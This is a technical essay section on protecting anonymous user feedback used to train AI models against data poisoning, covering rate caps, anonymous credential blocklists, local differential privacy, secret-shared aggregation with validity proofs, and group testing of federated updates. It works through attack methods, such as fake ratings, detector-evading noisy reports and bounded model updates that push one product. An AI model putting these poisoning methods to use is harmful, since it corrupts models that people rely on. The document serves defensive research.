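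A low cap also reduces attackers' share of the ratings, because attackers use their whole allowance and most other people don't. Suppose that honest contributors average 3.5 ratings a week and attackers hold 1% of the credentials. With a weekly cap of 20, the attackers could supply about 5.5% of the ratings. With a cap of 4, they could supply only about 1.1% if honest contributors rated about as often as before. But the lower cap would stop the most active honest contributors from submitting ratings for much of the week, and they may be the ones who rate most carefully.

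With Cliqz's digests, the service could keep the general cap high but allow each credential only one rating per product per week. The vitamin seller would then need 100 credentials to submit 100 ratings of one brand in a week, while an honest user could still rate 20 answers about different things. This rule would be simple for a shop with product numbers, but the service would have to decide which product each conversation was about, and the seller would look for prompts that it classified wrongly.

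### What stops someone from collecting credentials

Needing five credentials hinders an attacker only if one person can't easily get five. Douceur proved in 2002 that a large system can't ensure this without a central authority. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because if a newcomer needs three members' support, three dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like.

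In the systems above, the issuer acts as the authority, and it has to base its decision on something an attacker can't easily obtain in large numbers. Mozilla lists several candidates, including approved devices, paid subscriptions, phone numbers and accounts in good standing. Government identity wallets and *personhood credentials*, which an issuer gives to each person only once, are stricter options.

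| What the issuer requires | What an extra credential costs an attacker | Honest people it excludes | How a holder could sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing free account | Little, especially if bought in bulk | Few | Hand over the password |
| Paid subscription | The full price, month after month | People who can't or won't pay | Hand over the password, at a price that covers the fee |
| Approved device | One device, usable every week | Owners of unapproved or modified devices | Sell the device or rent out access to it |
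| Government wallet | Someone else's wallet, or a second document | People without the right papers or phone | Approve requests on the buyer's behalf |
| Personhood credential | Another person's cooperation | People who can't or won't enrol | Enrol and then hand over the credential |

A monthly subscription can cost an attacker more over time than a one-time phone purchase, even if the phone has the higher price. Suppose an approved phone costs $100 and a subscription costs $20 a month. Five phones would cost $500 and allow 5,200 ratings over a year, at about 10 cents each. Five subscriptions would cost $1,200 for the same number of ratings, or about 23 cents each. Either price would discourage someone who wanted to cause trouble for fun, but neither would deter a company with an advertising budget.

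Device attestation uses the manufacturer's hardware to prove what software a device is running. Apple has used it since 2022 to give out limited batches of Privacy Pass tokens. Mozilla, which makes a competing browser, objects that this makes access depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies and accepting their rules about software. A service that collected ratings this way would also get them mostly from owners of such hardware, just as one that required payment would get them mostly from subscribers.

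MoLE tries to avoid this by letting a service accept many kinds of Anchor, but that makes a strict cap difficult. The service can't see which Anchor vouched for someone, so it has to give everyone the same initial allowance, which Mozilla acknowledges must be set for the weakest Anchor. One person may also have relationships with several Anchors. If the vitamin seller has an email account, a phone contract, a VPN subscription and accounts with two shops, and the service accepts all five as Anchors, the seller could presumably get five credentials without inventing anyone. The service wouldn't notice, because the information that would reveal this is hidden to protect honest users.

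The service could avoid that by accepting a single issuer that checks for duplicates. A government is an obvious choice, and people may already hold a suitable government document, such as a digital driving licence. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a way to use one without changing how the government issues it. The phone proves that it holds a valid document from an accepted issuer, without revealing which issuer or anything written on the document. The phone also computes a number from a secret in the document and the current epoch, and the service accepts each number only once.

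This limits each document to one endorsement per epoch, but a person may have several documents. The draft warns that there is no upper limit on how many endorsements one user can obtain if the issuer doesn't help control the supply. For example, if a government replaces a lost licence without cancelling the old secret, the licence holder can obtain two endorsements per epoch.

A personhood credential is meant to close this gap, because its issuer checks whether each applicant has already enrolled. If the issuer made no mistakes, five credentials would require five people. The issuer might scan applicants' irises or check them against a population register. Either method gives it a sensitive record of everyone who has a credential, though with the cryptography described above, that record needn't reveal what anyone submitted.

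Those people might be easy to find. Someone who rates three answers a week has 17 unused ratings under a cap of 20 and would lose nothing by selling them. Anonymity makes selling safer because nobody can trace the false ratings to the seller. Locking the secret inside a phone stops the owner from copying it, but the owner can still take a fee to approve a stranger's requests. ACT makes careless sharing awkward because once one person spends the current credential, the other's copy stops working. Even if perfect proof of personhood holds each person to the cap, one buyer could still control many people's ratings.

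Selling allowances doesn't create new ones, so a lower cap leaves each person with less to sell. An issuer can also watch for suspicious enrolments, as Cliqz proposed. If forty new accounts with similar names request credentials from one network address in an hour, the issuer can refuse them before they contribute anything. But if it notices the pattern a week later, it can't find the ratings those accounts have already sent.

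## Excluding a poisoner without naming them

A weekly cap limits the vitamin seller to 20 ratings, but the seller can send 20 more the next week. To keep the seller out, the service has to turn away someone it has promised not to recognise. Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes seem to rule this out in the April 2026 version of the IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. Their system lets websites admit automated programs, or bots, without learning which bot is which. They state that it does not support deny lists, and that controls relying on knowing the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymous authentication.

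Yet cryptographers have been designing anonymous credentials with deny lists since 2007. Both positions can be right because they concern different kinds of list. Rescorla and Barnes mean a list of known bots that a site checks each visitor against. The cryptographers' lists contain bad submissions, and each visitor's device has to prove that it sent none of them. The service never learns who the abuser is, so the draft's general statement holds, but the lack of deny lists is specific to that one design.

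Rescorla and Barnes deliberately designed their system to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. The design leaves two partial substitutes for blocking one. The organisation that vouches for bots can refuse to vouch for a particular bot, though a site can't tell the organisation which bot misbehaved. A site can also accept only bots from certain organisations, but the more narrowly each organisation chooses its members, the more its name reveals about them.

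### How a list of submissions can exclude a person

These systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a statement is true. In outline, they work as follows:

1. The contributor's device picks a secret number *k*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
2. With each rating, the device picks a random number *r* and computes a ticket, *t* = *F*(*k*, *r*). *F* is a scrambling function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know *k*. The device sends *r* and *t* with the rating.
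3. If staff decide that the rating is false, they add its *r* and *t* to a public blocklist.
4. From then on, every device that sends a rating has to prove that its *k* is certified, that its new ticket comes from that *k*, and that *F*(*k*, *r*ⱼ) ≠ *t*ⱼ for every pair on the list.

Suppose *F*(*k*, *r*) is the remainder when *r*ᵏ is divided by 23. The seller's secret *k* is 5, and an honest customer's is 7. The seller sends one rating with *r* = 2 and another with *r* = 4, so the tickets are 9 and 12, which look unrelated. Staff put the first pair, (2, 9), on the list. The customer's device computes *F*(7, 2), gets 13 and can prove that this isn't 9. The seller's device gets 9 again, so no valid proof exists and the seller can't send another rating. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find *k* by trying every possibility.

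Listing one ticket therefore blocks anything the seller later sends with that credential, but it doesn't identify or remove what they have already sent. If the seller has already sent 300 ratings and staff recognise one as false, the other 299 stay in the training data, and the service can't tell which they are.

Staff also have to recognise that first false rating from its content or effect, so a blocklist is of little use against the seller unless another method, such as a search for clusters, has already identified the false ratings.

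### Making the proofs cheaper

Before these systems, a service that wanted to exclude anonymous users usually relied on a trusted third party that could reveal who they were or link their activity. In *BLAC*, Tsang, Au and colleagues call this too strong a punishment for misbehaviour. BLAC needs no such party, but both the device and the server must process the entire blocklist for every submission. With 4 million entries, each proof would be about 549 MiB, which is far too large to send with a thumbs-up rating.

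In a successor called PEREA, each device instead proves that none of its own last few tickets is on the list, so the length of the list matters much less. However, every device must check the same small number of tickets, so people can submit only a few items before moderators have reviewed the earlier ones.

*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) returned to searching the whole list but lets the device reuse its work. The device divides the list into chunks, proves once for each chunk that it has no ticket there, and stores the proofs. For each submission, it combines them into one short proof, disguised so that the service can't link it to earlier ones. The server's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Sites can also combine their blocklists without linking a person's activity across sites.

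A new user still has to process the whole list once. *ShadowBlock* (2025) points out that removing one entry to unblock someone also forces all the remaining users to redo proofs, although SNARKBlock's chunks should limit this work to the part of the list that changed. In *ALPACA*, Kim, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) have since designed proofs that users can update and that stay the same size however long the list grows.

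*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lets a service do more than block people. The contributor's device keeps an account record, and the server holds only a sealed version that it can't read. When staff find a false rating, they post its ticket on a public board with an instruction, such as "ban" or "subtract three points". The device has to look up its recent tickets on the board and apply any instructions to its own record.

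The seller can't ignore the board and keep sending ratings, because before each new rating the device must prove that it has checked all its open tickets recently, for example within the past 24 hours, and followed the instructions it found. It can't reuse an older copy of the record, because every update uses up a serial number and the server rejects any number it has seen before.

| | BLAC | SNARKBlock | zk-promises |
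|---|---|---|---|
| What the device checks | Every listed ticket, every time | Every listed ticket once, then only changes | Its own recent tickets |
| Data sent with each submission | About 549 MiB for 4 million entries | About 130 KiB for 4 million entries | Less than 1 KiB |
| Server's work per submission | Proportional to the length of the list | Grows with the logarithm of its length | About 2.8 milliseconds |
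| Which old submissions can lead to a block | Any, while the credential lasts | Any, while the credential lasts | Only those whose tickets have not expired |

In tests of zk-promises, a fast desktop computer took 0.3 to 1.1 seconds to do the user's side of each operation, depending on the operation and the size of the board. One server could handle 268 requests a second, compared with an average of 18 edits a second across all of Wikipedia. A phone would presumably take longer than the desktop, but it could do the work while its owner was typing.

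### Blocking participants whose updates stay hidden

A blocklist can also work when the server can't read individual submissions. In secure aggregation, devices that train a shared model send their updates in a form that reveals only the sum to the server. Some versions also require each device to prove that its hidden update obeys a rule, such as a limit on its size. The server can then reject an update that breaks the rule and, if it knows which device sent the update, ban that device. If devices take a new anonymous credential for every round of training, a banned device can return in the next round.

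*WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) closed this gap by adding a blocklist to ACORN, an existing system of this kind. Before each round, a device proves that it has a registered identity, that its new credential comes from that identity, and that no credential on the blocklist does. The device links the three proofs using SNARKBlock's method, so the server can verify that they concern the same identity but cannot tell which one.

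When an update breaks the rule, the server removes it from that round's sum. The other devices reconstruct the random numbers that concealed it, because the sum would otherwise be wrong. WhiteCloak can also find a device whose wrong key would have scrambled the result. ACORN can detect this problem but can't identify the device that caused it. Updates from earlier rounds stay in the model.

With 500 devices and 25 of them on the blocklist, the additions took 1.4 to 1.8 seconds per round and used about 36 KB of data per device. The extra time was 0.34% of the total for the largest model tested. It depends very little on model size, because the device proves facts about its identity, not about the numbers in its update.

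This works only under demanding assumptions. An issuer has to check everyone's real identity so that nobody can register twice, though it needn't learn what anyone contributes. Devices have to hide their network addresses, for example with Tor. The server may try to infer private information from the data it receives, but it has to follow the protocol. Lu and colleagues sketch a shared public record that would let devices check a dishonest server's decisions, but they leave its full design for later.

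WhiteCloak also defines misbehaviour narrowly, blocking only devices that break a rule about their updates or use the wrong key. A device that uses an update of ordinary size to train the shared model to prefer one vitamin brand has broken no rule, so it will never appear on the list.

### Reputation without a visible history

Blocking is a crude response to a single bad rating. *BLACR* (2011) extended BLAC so that a service could give good and bad scores to anonymous submissions, and people could prove that their total was high enough without showing which submissions it came from. With zk-promises, a service can keep several scores for each person, for example one for spam and one for quality. The device proves that

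*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ > θ,

where the *s* values are its hidden scores, the *w* values are public weights and θ is the threshold. The service learns only that the total is high enough.

The cap can also depend on the score. In an example from Shih and colleagues, people with a reputation above ten can make ten edits a day and everyone else can make one. This makes a new account less useful, since it starts with no reputation.

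A patient attacker can earn that reputation. Suppose a service used the same limits for ratings and gave one point for each rating it judged good. The seller could rate answers about tax and cooking honestly for 11 days, reach a score of 11, and then send ten false ratings a day. A hundred false ratings would take 21 days in all, compared with 100 days at one a day. They would take ten days under a flat limit of ten a day, so the reputation rule delays this campaign by only 11 days. An attacker who wanted just five false ratings wouldn't need a reputation, because a new account could send them in five days.

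A service with linked histories might notice that an account suddenly started praising one vitamin brand. A service that uses anonymous reputation can check only that each rating comes from someone with a good enough score. The seller could also buy established accounts, whose higher limits make them more useful to an attacker than new ones.

The service also has to decide which ratings deserve points. Wikipedia can judge an edit by whether other editors revert it, but there is no correct answer to check a thumbs-up against. If the service awarded points for agreeing with the majority, people who sincerely disagreed would gradually lose influence, and an attacker could earn points by copying popular opinions.

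### Poison discovered months later

If staff discover in June that a rating from March was false, BLAC and SNARKBlock still let them block its sender, as long as the service kept the ticket. The seller's device doesn't need a record of the rating, because it can recompute the ticket from *k* and the listed *r*.

With zk-promises, the March ticket would probably have expired. Shih and colleagues suggest an expiry time of 24 hours for Wikipedia because editors make 90% of their reverts within five hours. Poisoned ratings may have no visible effect until the service has trained and released a new model, so their tickets need a much longer expiry time.

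A longer expiry time is possible but requires more computing. Someone who sends 20 ratings a week would have about 257 open tickets under a 90-day limit. At up to 0.585 seconds each, the figure for the Wikipedia example, checking them all could take two and a half minutes of computing a day. Checking them in batches would reduce that time. The device would also have to keep a list of its owner's submissions from the past 90 days, which a thief or a court could obtain.

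### Mistaken blocks

A detector accurate enough for filtering training data can be far too inaccurate for blocking people. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 20 honest ratings a week has an 18% chance of at least one false flag that week. If a single flag led to a permanent block, the service would lose nearly a fifth of such contributors in the first week.

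WhiteCloak therefore allows a device a set number of violations before blocking it. If the service in this example waited for three flags in the same week, it would block about one honest contributor in a thousand each week, which adds up to about 5% over a year. The rule would not protect people whose submissions the detector consistently flags by mistake. If it wrongly flags 30% of the submissions from people who write in a regional dialect, each of them has about a 96% chance of reaching three flags in a week.

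Lu and colleagues propose two further protections: blocks end automatically after a fixed time, and blocked devices can appeal. To appeal, a device resubmits its original proof, and the server checks again whether the update obeyed the rule. This works because the rule is mathematical, but someone who sincerely liked a vitamin brand has no comparable proof to submit.

That person could still appeal without giving a name. Their device can recognise which listed ticket is its own, so they know which rating caused the block and could prove that they sent it. They could also choose to prove that they sent some other ratings, which would give staff an honest history to consider. The service would have to build a way to do this and have someone read the appeals. If it just publishes a list of tickets, a blocked contributor will see only that their ratings have stopped working.

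### Coming back under a new credential

A block applies to the secret *k*, not to the person. If the seller can get another credential with just an email address, that credential will have a new secret that matches nothing on the list. WhiteCloak therefore assumes that the issuer checks real identities, and the block lasts only as long as the issuer can prevent the same person from enrolling twice.

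Routine renewal can also undo a block. If an issuer replaces every credential once a year to guard against stolen secrets, everyone on the blocklist gets an unblocked credential. To prevent this, the issuer could require each device to prove before renewal that its old secret had no tickets on the list. The issuer would also have to refuse anyone who claimed to have lost the old credential, because the seller could make the same claim. That would lock out honest people whose phones had broken.

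### Whether a ticket is an identifier

Without the secret *k*, nobody can tell whether two stored tickets came from the same contributor. But anyone who obtains *k* from the seller's phone can recompute every BLAC or SNARKBlock ticket the seller ever sent and find all the matching ratings.

A powerful enough quantum computer could someday recover *k* from a single BLAC ticket, without access to the phone, because BLAC computes tickets by raising a number to the power *k*. The same attack could work on the abandoned ARC design. SNARKBlock instead uses a hash function, for which no comparable attack is known.

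The blocklist can also reveal who sent a submission. Suppose twelve employees are testing a chatbot and the service blocks the author of one rude comment. If one of the twelve stops sending ratings that day, the others can guess who wrote it. A dishonest service could do this on purpose by listing a harmless submission to see who stops participating. It could then take that submission off the list and try another, gradually reconstructing what one person had sent.

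Showing different lists to different people would make this even easier. Shih and colleagues warn that a dishonest server could give one person a special list that blocks everyone else, so whoever still got through would have to be that person. Devices can guard against this by comparing short digests of their lists. They also need to hide their network addresses, since a service that can recognise a visitor by address can detect when that visitor stops returning.

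Reputation scores and repeated violations cause similar problems in small groups. If only three people have a score above 500, proving a score that high narrows the sender down to those three. In WhiteCloak, the server must learn how many times a device has already broken the rules. If it has flagged only one device before, it can link that device's second violation to the first.

European data protection law might be stricter, since under the regulators' draft guidelines a person is identified once an organisation can single them out for different treatment. Listing a ticket changes how the service treats exactly one person, even though it can't recognise that person. Regulators don't seem to have ruled on such a case, so a company would take a risk by describing its ratings as anonymous on the grounds that they carry only tickets.

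### What is in use

No service that learns from its users appears to use any of these systems to exclude poisoners. The *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) comes with a warning that it is for performance testing only and is full of security vulnerabilities. The WhiteCloak experiments ran on a desktop computer. Research continues on other uses, such as moderating anonymous chat groups (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2025, *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging*).

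The most similar scheme to reach large numbers of devices is Intel's version of Direct Anonymous Attestation, the kind of signature that Cliqz used. Intel could list signatures from compromised chips, and other chips would then prove that they hadn't made any of those signatures. As with BLAC, this took time proportional to the length of the list. But Intel was excluding stolen chip secrets, which are much easier to define than insincere thumbs-up ratings.

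## Checking submissions the service cannot read

Someone has to recognise a false rating, usually by reading it, before staff can blocklist it. Two kinds of privacy design prevent that reading by hiding a submission's content as well as its sender. Each device either adds random noise to its answer or splits the answer between two servers, neither of which can read its half. Both designs work for numbers and choices from a list, but they are much less useful to a company that trains a chatbot on rated conversations, because the company needs the text.

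### Noise added on the device

*Local differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn from a single submission by having the user's device add random noise before sending it. Google and Apple have both used it to collect usage data. The oldest method, randomized response, dates from 1965. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) uses randomized response to show why noise helps attackers.

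Write a thumbs-up as *x* = +1 and a thumbs-down as *x* = −1. The device sends

*y* = *x* with probability (1 + ε)/2, and *y* = −*x* with probability (1 − ε)/2.

A smaller ε means more privacy. (In this version, ε is about half the privacy parameter in the formal definition.) At ε = 0.1, the device sends the true answer only 55% of the time, so one message reveals very little about its sender. But the average message is ε times the average answer, so the service can estimate the true average from *n* messages:

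estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ / ε.

Dividing by ε recovers the faint signal in the honest messages, but it also magnifies false ones. If an attacker changes *m* messages from −1 to +1, the estimate rises by

2*m* / (ε*n*).

Suppose there are 1,000,000 messages, and 1,000 devices whose owners would have given a thumbs-down come under an attacker's control.

| What the attacker does | Shift without noise | Shift at ε = 0.1 |
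|---|---|---|
| Gives a false answer and lets the device add noise as usual | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Makes every device send +1 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Changes 1,000 messages that were going to be −1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The scale runs from −1 to 1, so a shift of 0.02 raises approval by one percentage point. The middle row is the most realistic, because nearly half of the devices would have sent +1 by chance. Skipping the noise makes each of the attacker's devices more than five times as effective as one that lies but still adds noise. Without noise, the attacker would need about 5,500 devices to do the same damage.

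The noise also makes a small attack hard to detect. With a million honest messages at ε = 0.1, the estimate has a random error of about 0.01, so a shift of 0.011 could easily be chance. If attackers controlled 10,000 devices, the shift would be about 0.11, far too large to be chance, but the service still couldn't tell whether attackers or a real change in opinion had caused it.

A cleverer method of adding noise would not solve this. Cheu and colleagues proved that it affects every locally private method in which devices send their messages without a back-and-forth exchange. For any such method, attackers can make an evenly divided population look exactly like one that leans one way, with a lean of order

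(1/ε) (1/√*n* + *m*/*n*).

The first part is the random error from honest submissions, and the second is the error the attackers add. The proof, like Qiao and Valiant's, constructs two scenarios that the service can't tell apart.

Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable. If people choose among *d* options, attackers can shift the estimated shares by up to about

*m*√*d* / (ε*n*),

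adding up the errors over all the options. Suppose a million people name their favourite of 100 vitamin brands, ε is 0.5, and an attacker controls 10,000 of the devices. Leaving out constant factors, the attacker can cause a total error of about 0.2, compared with 0.01 from simply lying. With about 5% of the devices, the attacker could make the results worthless. Cheu and colleagues also found that several popular methods are much easier to manipulate than the best ones, even though they are just as accurate when everyone is honest. A company that compares methods only on accuracy could therefore pick a bad one without realising it.

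Linking each device's messages would expose the simplest attackers. At ε = 0.1, an honest device sends +1 at most 55% of the time, so the chance that it does so 20 times in a row is at most about one in 156,000. But linking answers to the same question also weakens honest people's privacy, which is why Apple limits how often each device contributes.

### Detecting an attack without finding the attackers

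A noisy report on a long list of options contains more information than a single thumbs-up, and careless attackers leave traces in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, tested defences on several common methods. In one of them, the device starts with a row of *d* digits, which has a 1 for the user's own item and 0 everywhere else. It keeps the 1 with probability ½ and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability

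1 / (*e*^ε + 1).

At ε = 1 with 1,024 items, an honest report contains about 275 ones. An attacker who wants to promote ten items puts a 1 next to each of them in every fake report. To make the report look normal, the attacker then adds ones at random until it has exactly 275.

This makes the fake reports too regular. The number of ones in an honest report varies, and only about 3% of honest reports have exactly 275. If 5% of a million reports are fake, all 50,000 fake reports have exactly 275 ones, compared with about 27,000 of the honest reports. The defence by Li and colleagues checks for excesses like this and then for a group of reports that all support the same items. Its F1 score was about 0.8 in most tests of this attack, compared with about 0.3 for the best earlier method.

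The team then designed an attack that avoids the mistake by varying the number of ones as honest devices do. Both detectors scored zero against this attack on all three datasets, even when 10% of the reports were fake.

A second test checks whether an attack is under way without identifying the fake reports. Each honest person has one item, so the estimated counts for all the items should add up to the number of people. A fake report can support several items, which pushes the total too high. Noise can do the same, so the test ignores items whose counts are small enough to come from noise alone.

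Li and colleagues ran this test 40 times in each setting, with an attack in half of the runs. When at least 5% of the reports came from the more careful attack, the test was almost always right. At 1%, its accuracy ranged from 98% down to 50%, which is no better than chance. On a dataset of 218,477 emoji choices, its accuracy was 50% with every method tested, so about 2,200 fake reports went unnoticed.

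When the test does find an attack, the service knows that its results are wrong but not which reports to remove. It can throw out the whole collection and start again, or try to repair the estimates. Li and colleagues found that the most useful repair was also one of the simplest: requiring that no item's share is negative and that the shares add up to one.

No test can detect someone who lies and then lets the device add noise as usual, because that person's reports follow the same rules as everyone else's. If the vitamin seller uses an unmodified app and names the brand as a favourite, the report is identical to a sincere customer's. The second test is also of very little use for a yes-or-no question, because estimated approval would have to exceed 100% to reveal false reports.

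A service can instead try to prevent devices from skipping the noise. In two of the methods, the server can make some of the random choices, which leaves attackers less to control. Li and colleagues found these versions harder to attack. Cheu and colleagues suggest that software attestation could prove that a device added its noise properly. If attestation worked, attackers could still lie, but each lie would count only once.

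### Splitting a submission between two servers

Cheu and colleagues also recommend cryptography, such as secure aggregation, that reveals a total without adding heavy noise to each answer. The simplest version uses secret sharing, in which a device splits a number into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers.

Suppose three people give ratings of 5, 4 and 3 stars, and the servers keep only remainders after division by 97. To hide the 5, the first person's device sends server A a random number, 61. It sends server B 41, because 61 + 41 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5.

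| Rating | Part for server A | Part for server B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 41 |
| 4 | 20 | 81 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 |
| Sum | 74 | 35 |

Each server receives only random numbers. When servers A and B publish their sums, anyone can add 74 and 35 to get 109. Dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 12, which is the correct total. Real systems do the same arithmetic with a number much larger than 97.

The published total can still reveal something about individuals, especially in a small group, so the servers may add noise to it. They need much less noise than the devices would, because they add it once to the total instead of to every answer. The attacker's 1,000 devices would then shift the average by 0.002, the same as without noise.

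This protects contributors only if the two servers don't combine their parts, so different organisations have to run them. This is a stricter form of divided custody, because each server's part is useless by itself.

Secret sharing is vulnerable to dishonest contributors. Suppose 1,000 customers rate a vitamin brand and the average is 3 stars. If the seller adds 300 five-star ratings, the average rises to 3.46. The seller could get the same result with a single rating of 465 stars. Neither server could detect this, because a part of 465 looks as random as a part of 5.

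### Proving that a hidden rating is allowed

A *validity proof* shows that a submission the service cannot read obeys a stated rule. Prio, a system from 2017, combined such proofs with secret sharing. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version called Prio3. This specification, known as VDAF, was still a draft in August 2026.

To send a star rating, a device can use five hidden numbers, one for each possible rating. A five-star rating is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The device has to prove two things:

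- The five numbers add up to 1.
- Each number *b* satisfies *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1.

The first is easy to check because each server can add up its own parts. Checking the second requires multiplying hidden numbers, which the servers can't do with their parts alone. So the device does the multiplications, encodes the results in a polynomial and sends each server a part of that too.

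The servers check the polynomial at a random point. If the device did the multiplications correctly, the check always succeeds. If it cheated, its polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree 10, for example, can agree at no more than 10 points. For this kind of proof, the servers choose from more than 10³⁸ points, so a cheating device has practically no chance of passing. The servers learn only whether the rating is valid. They must keep their checking key secret from the devices, because anyone who knew it could forge a proof.

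The 465-star rating now fails, so the seller has to go back to sending 300 separate fives. Validity proofs also make a limit on submissions far more useful, because a limit would achieve very little if one rating could add hundreds of stars. If each person can send two ratings a week and each rating can add at most five stars, nobody can add more than ten stars a week.

A related protocol, Poplar, finds every short phrase that at least *T* people have submitted and is meant to keep rarer ones hidden. Although one person with a single report can't get a phrase into the results alone, someone with *T* fake devices can add any phrase, however false or offensive.

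The proofs protect the total from dishonest devices but not from dishonest servers. Barnes and colleagues warn that either server can alter its own sum and so change the result without being detected. A company that hires a second organisation to protect its users' privacy therefore gives that organisation a way to poison the data.

### Valid ratings that are false

No proof can show that someone's rating is sincere. In the vitamin example, each of the seller's 300 fives is as valid as an honest customer's. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) states this limit. If the rule is that heights must lie between 80 and 250 cm, nobody can claim to be 400 cm tall, but an attacker can submit as many false heights within the range as the system will accept.

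Their protocol, DAP, sets out how devices and the two servers exchange the parts and proofs. It was still a draft on 21 October 2026. The IETF working group had reached consensus on it, but it needed another revision and was waiting for a document it refers to.

DAP can reject exact copies of a report because each report has a random number that the servers record. A device can still create new reports with the same rating, so each device also needs a limit on how many reports it can send. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest requiring devices to authenticate themselves and limiting how often each one can upload.

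Fake contributors also threaten privacy. Suppose a dishonest operator of one server wants to know how one person voted. The operator can fill a group with 999 made-up votes, add that person's vote and subtract the 999 known votes from the total. A minimum group size of 1,000 offers no protection unless the other server can verify that the votes came from different people. Even a system that hides every answer may therefore need evidence that its contributors are distinct.

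That evidence need not identify the contributors to the servers. A separate proxy can check each device, remove its network address and pass on its report. A device can also attach an anonymous token, such as one from Privacy Pass, which both servers can check. Either way, the service can limit submissions without linking them to each other or reading them. But DAP doesn't require devices to authenticate, because many apps have no login and no obvious way to tell a real device from a fake one.

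The service also has to decide what to measure before it collects anything. If it asks only for the average rating, it can't later search for repeated phrases or for ratings that arrived together with similar prompts. Asking for the number of ratings at each star level reveals more, such as a sudden jump in five-star ratings for one brand.

An attack is very hard to undo if staff discover it after the total is published. DAP allows the servers to publish each group's total only once, because if they published a second total without one suspicious report, anyone could subtract it from the first and learn what that report contained. The service can either discard the whole group or keep a total it knows is wrong.

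### Billions of hidden reports

This technology is already widely used for statistics about software. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains why the company wanted it for the Firefox browser. If a website became much slower overnight, Mozilla's engineers could probably find the cause, but they could not have noticed the change without collecting data about the sites people visit.

Firefox now uses Divvi Up, a service from the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt. ISRG runs one of the two servers and its customer runs the other. According to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), Divvi Up processed more than 4.5 billion reports in just over three years and sometimes handles more than 450 million in a week. A device can prepare a report in less than a millisecond.

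Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, estimate that hosting the second server costs about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, or less than $5 per million reports. Finding an independent organisation willing to run the server has been harder than paying for it.

These figures show that checking hidden submissions is practical for a large service, but not how well the checks work against poisoning, since neither account reports how many submissions failed a check or whether anyone tried to distort the results. Page loading times are also a much less attractive target than product ratings, because few people would gain from falsifying them.

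### Limiting the size of model updates

Secure aggregation also works in federated learning, but it prevents the server from comparing updates, which FoolsGold relies on. Without any check, one participant could control the model. If the server averages 1,000 updates, an attacker can move the model by a chosen amount by sending an update 1,000 times that large.

RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN prevent this with validity proofs, which commonly limit the length of each update. If the update consists of the numbers *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the device proves that

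√( *u*₁² + *u*₂² + … ) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is a limit that everyone knows. One attacker among 1,000 devices can then move the average by no more than *B*/1,000.

This is far more work than proving that a rating has five stars, because the proof has to cover every parameter in a model that may have millions. The WhiteCloak timings imply that each round with ACORN took several minutes for the largest model tested.

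The limit restricts how far each attacker can push the model, but not in which direction. Suppose an attacker controls 50 of the 1,000 devices, and every update has the maximum length *B*. The attacker's updates all point the same way, so their combined length is 50*B*. If the 950 honest updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel out, leaving a combined length of only about √950 × *B*, or 31*B*. The attacker would then have more effect than all the honest participants together.

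Honest updates are not that scattered, because they all help with the model's main task. The attacker therefore couldn't easily ruin the whole model. But few honest devices have data about a single vitamin brand, so their updates would do little to counteract a push in its favour. The attacker can also repeat a small push in every round.

A lower limit slows this attack, but it also affects honest participants with unusual data. If someone writes in a regional dialect, the shared model probably predicts their words badly, so their device produces a large update. The device has to shrink that update to fit the limit, so the model learns less from the people whose words it predicts worst.

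EIFFeL can also enforce other public rules, such as requiring each update to resemble one that the server computed from trusted data. This rule restricts the update's direction as well as its length. It works only if the trusted data covers what honest people are likely to contribute, and it tends to reject unusual updates, which may be the most useful to the service.

### Testing overlapping groups

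A server can sometimes find a bad participant without seeing anyone's update, by adding up the updates in several overlapping groups and testing each result. Suppose five participants form three groups:

- Group 1 contains participants 1, 3 and 4.
- Group 2 contains participants 2, 4 and 5.
- Group 3 contains participants 1, 4 and 5.

The server finds that the combined update from group 2 improves the model, while those from groups 1 and 3 make it worse. This suggests that participants 2, 4 and 5 are probably honest. If so, only participant 1 can explain the result in group 3. Participant 3 might also be malicious, but the server would need another group to find out.

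*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) tested this idea with 15 participants over 20 rounds of training. Its most successful method gives participants good or bad marks according to how their groups perform, and adds up the marks over many rounds. The attackers trained on mislabelled pictures to make the model worse overall. The table gives F1 scores when five of the 15 participants were attackers.

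| Data | Group tests, best single round | Group tests, all rounds | Comparison of individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pictures, similar for all participants | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Everyday pictures, different for each participant | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, different for each participant | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The last column shows the results of a simple detector with access to every update. It did best when participants had similar data. When their data differed, it did worse than the group tests because honest updates differed too. Hiding updates therefore doesn't always make detection less accurate, although a more advanced detector with the same access might have done better.

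For the group tests to work, the server must record which participants were in each group and add up each participant's marks under a lasting pseudonym. Replacing those pseudonyms with anonymous tokens would remove information the tests need.

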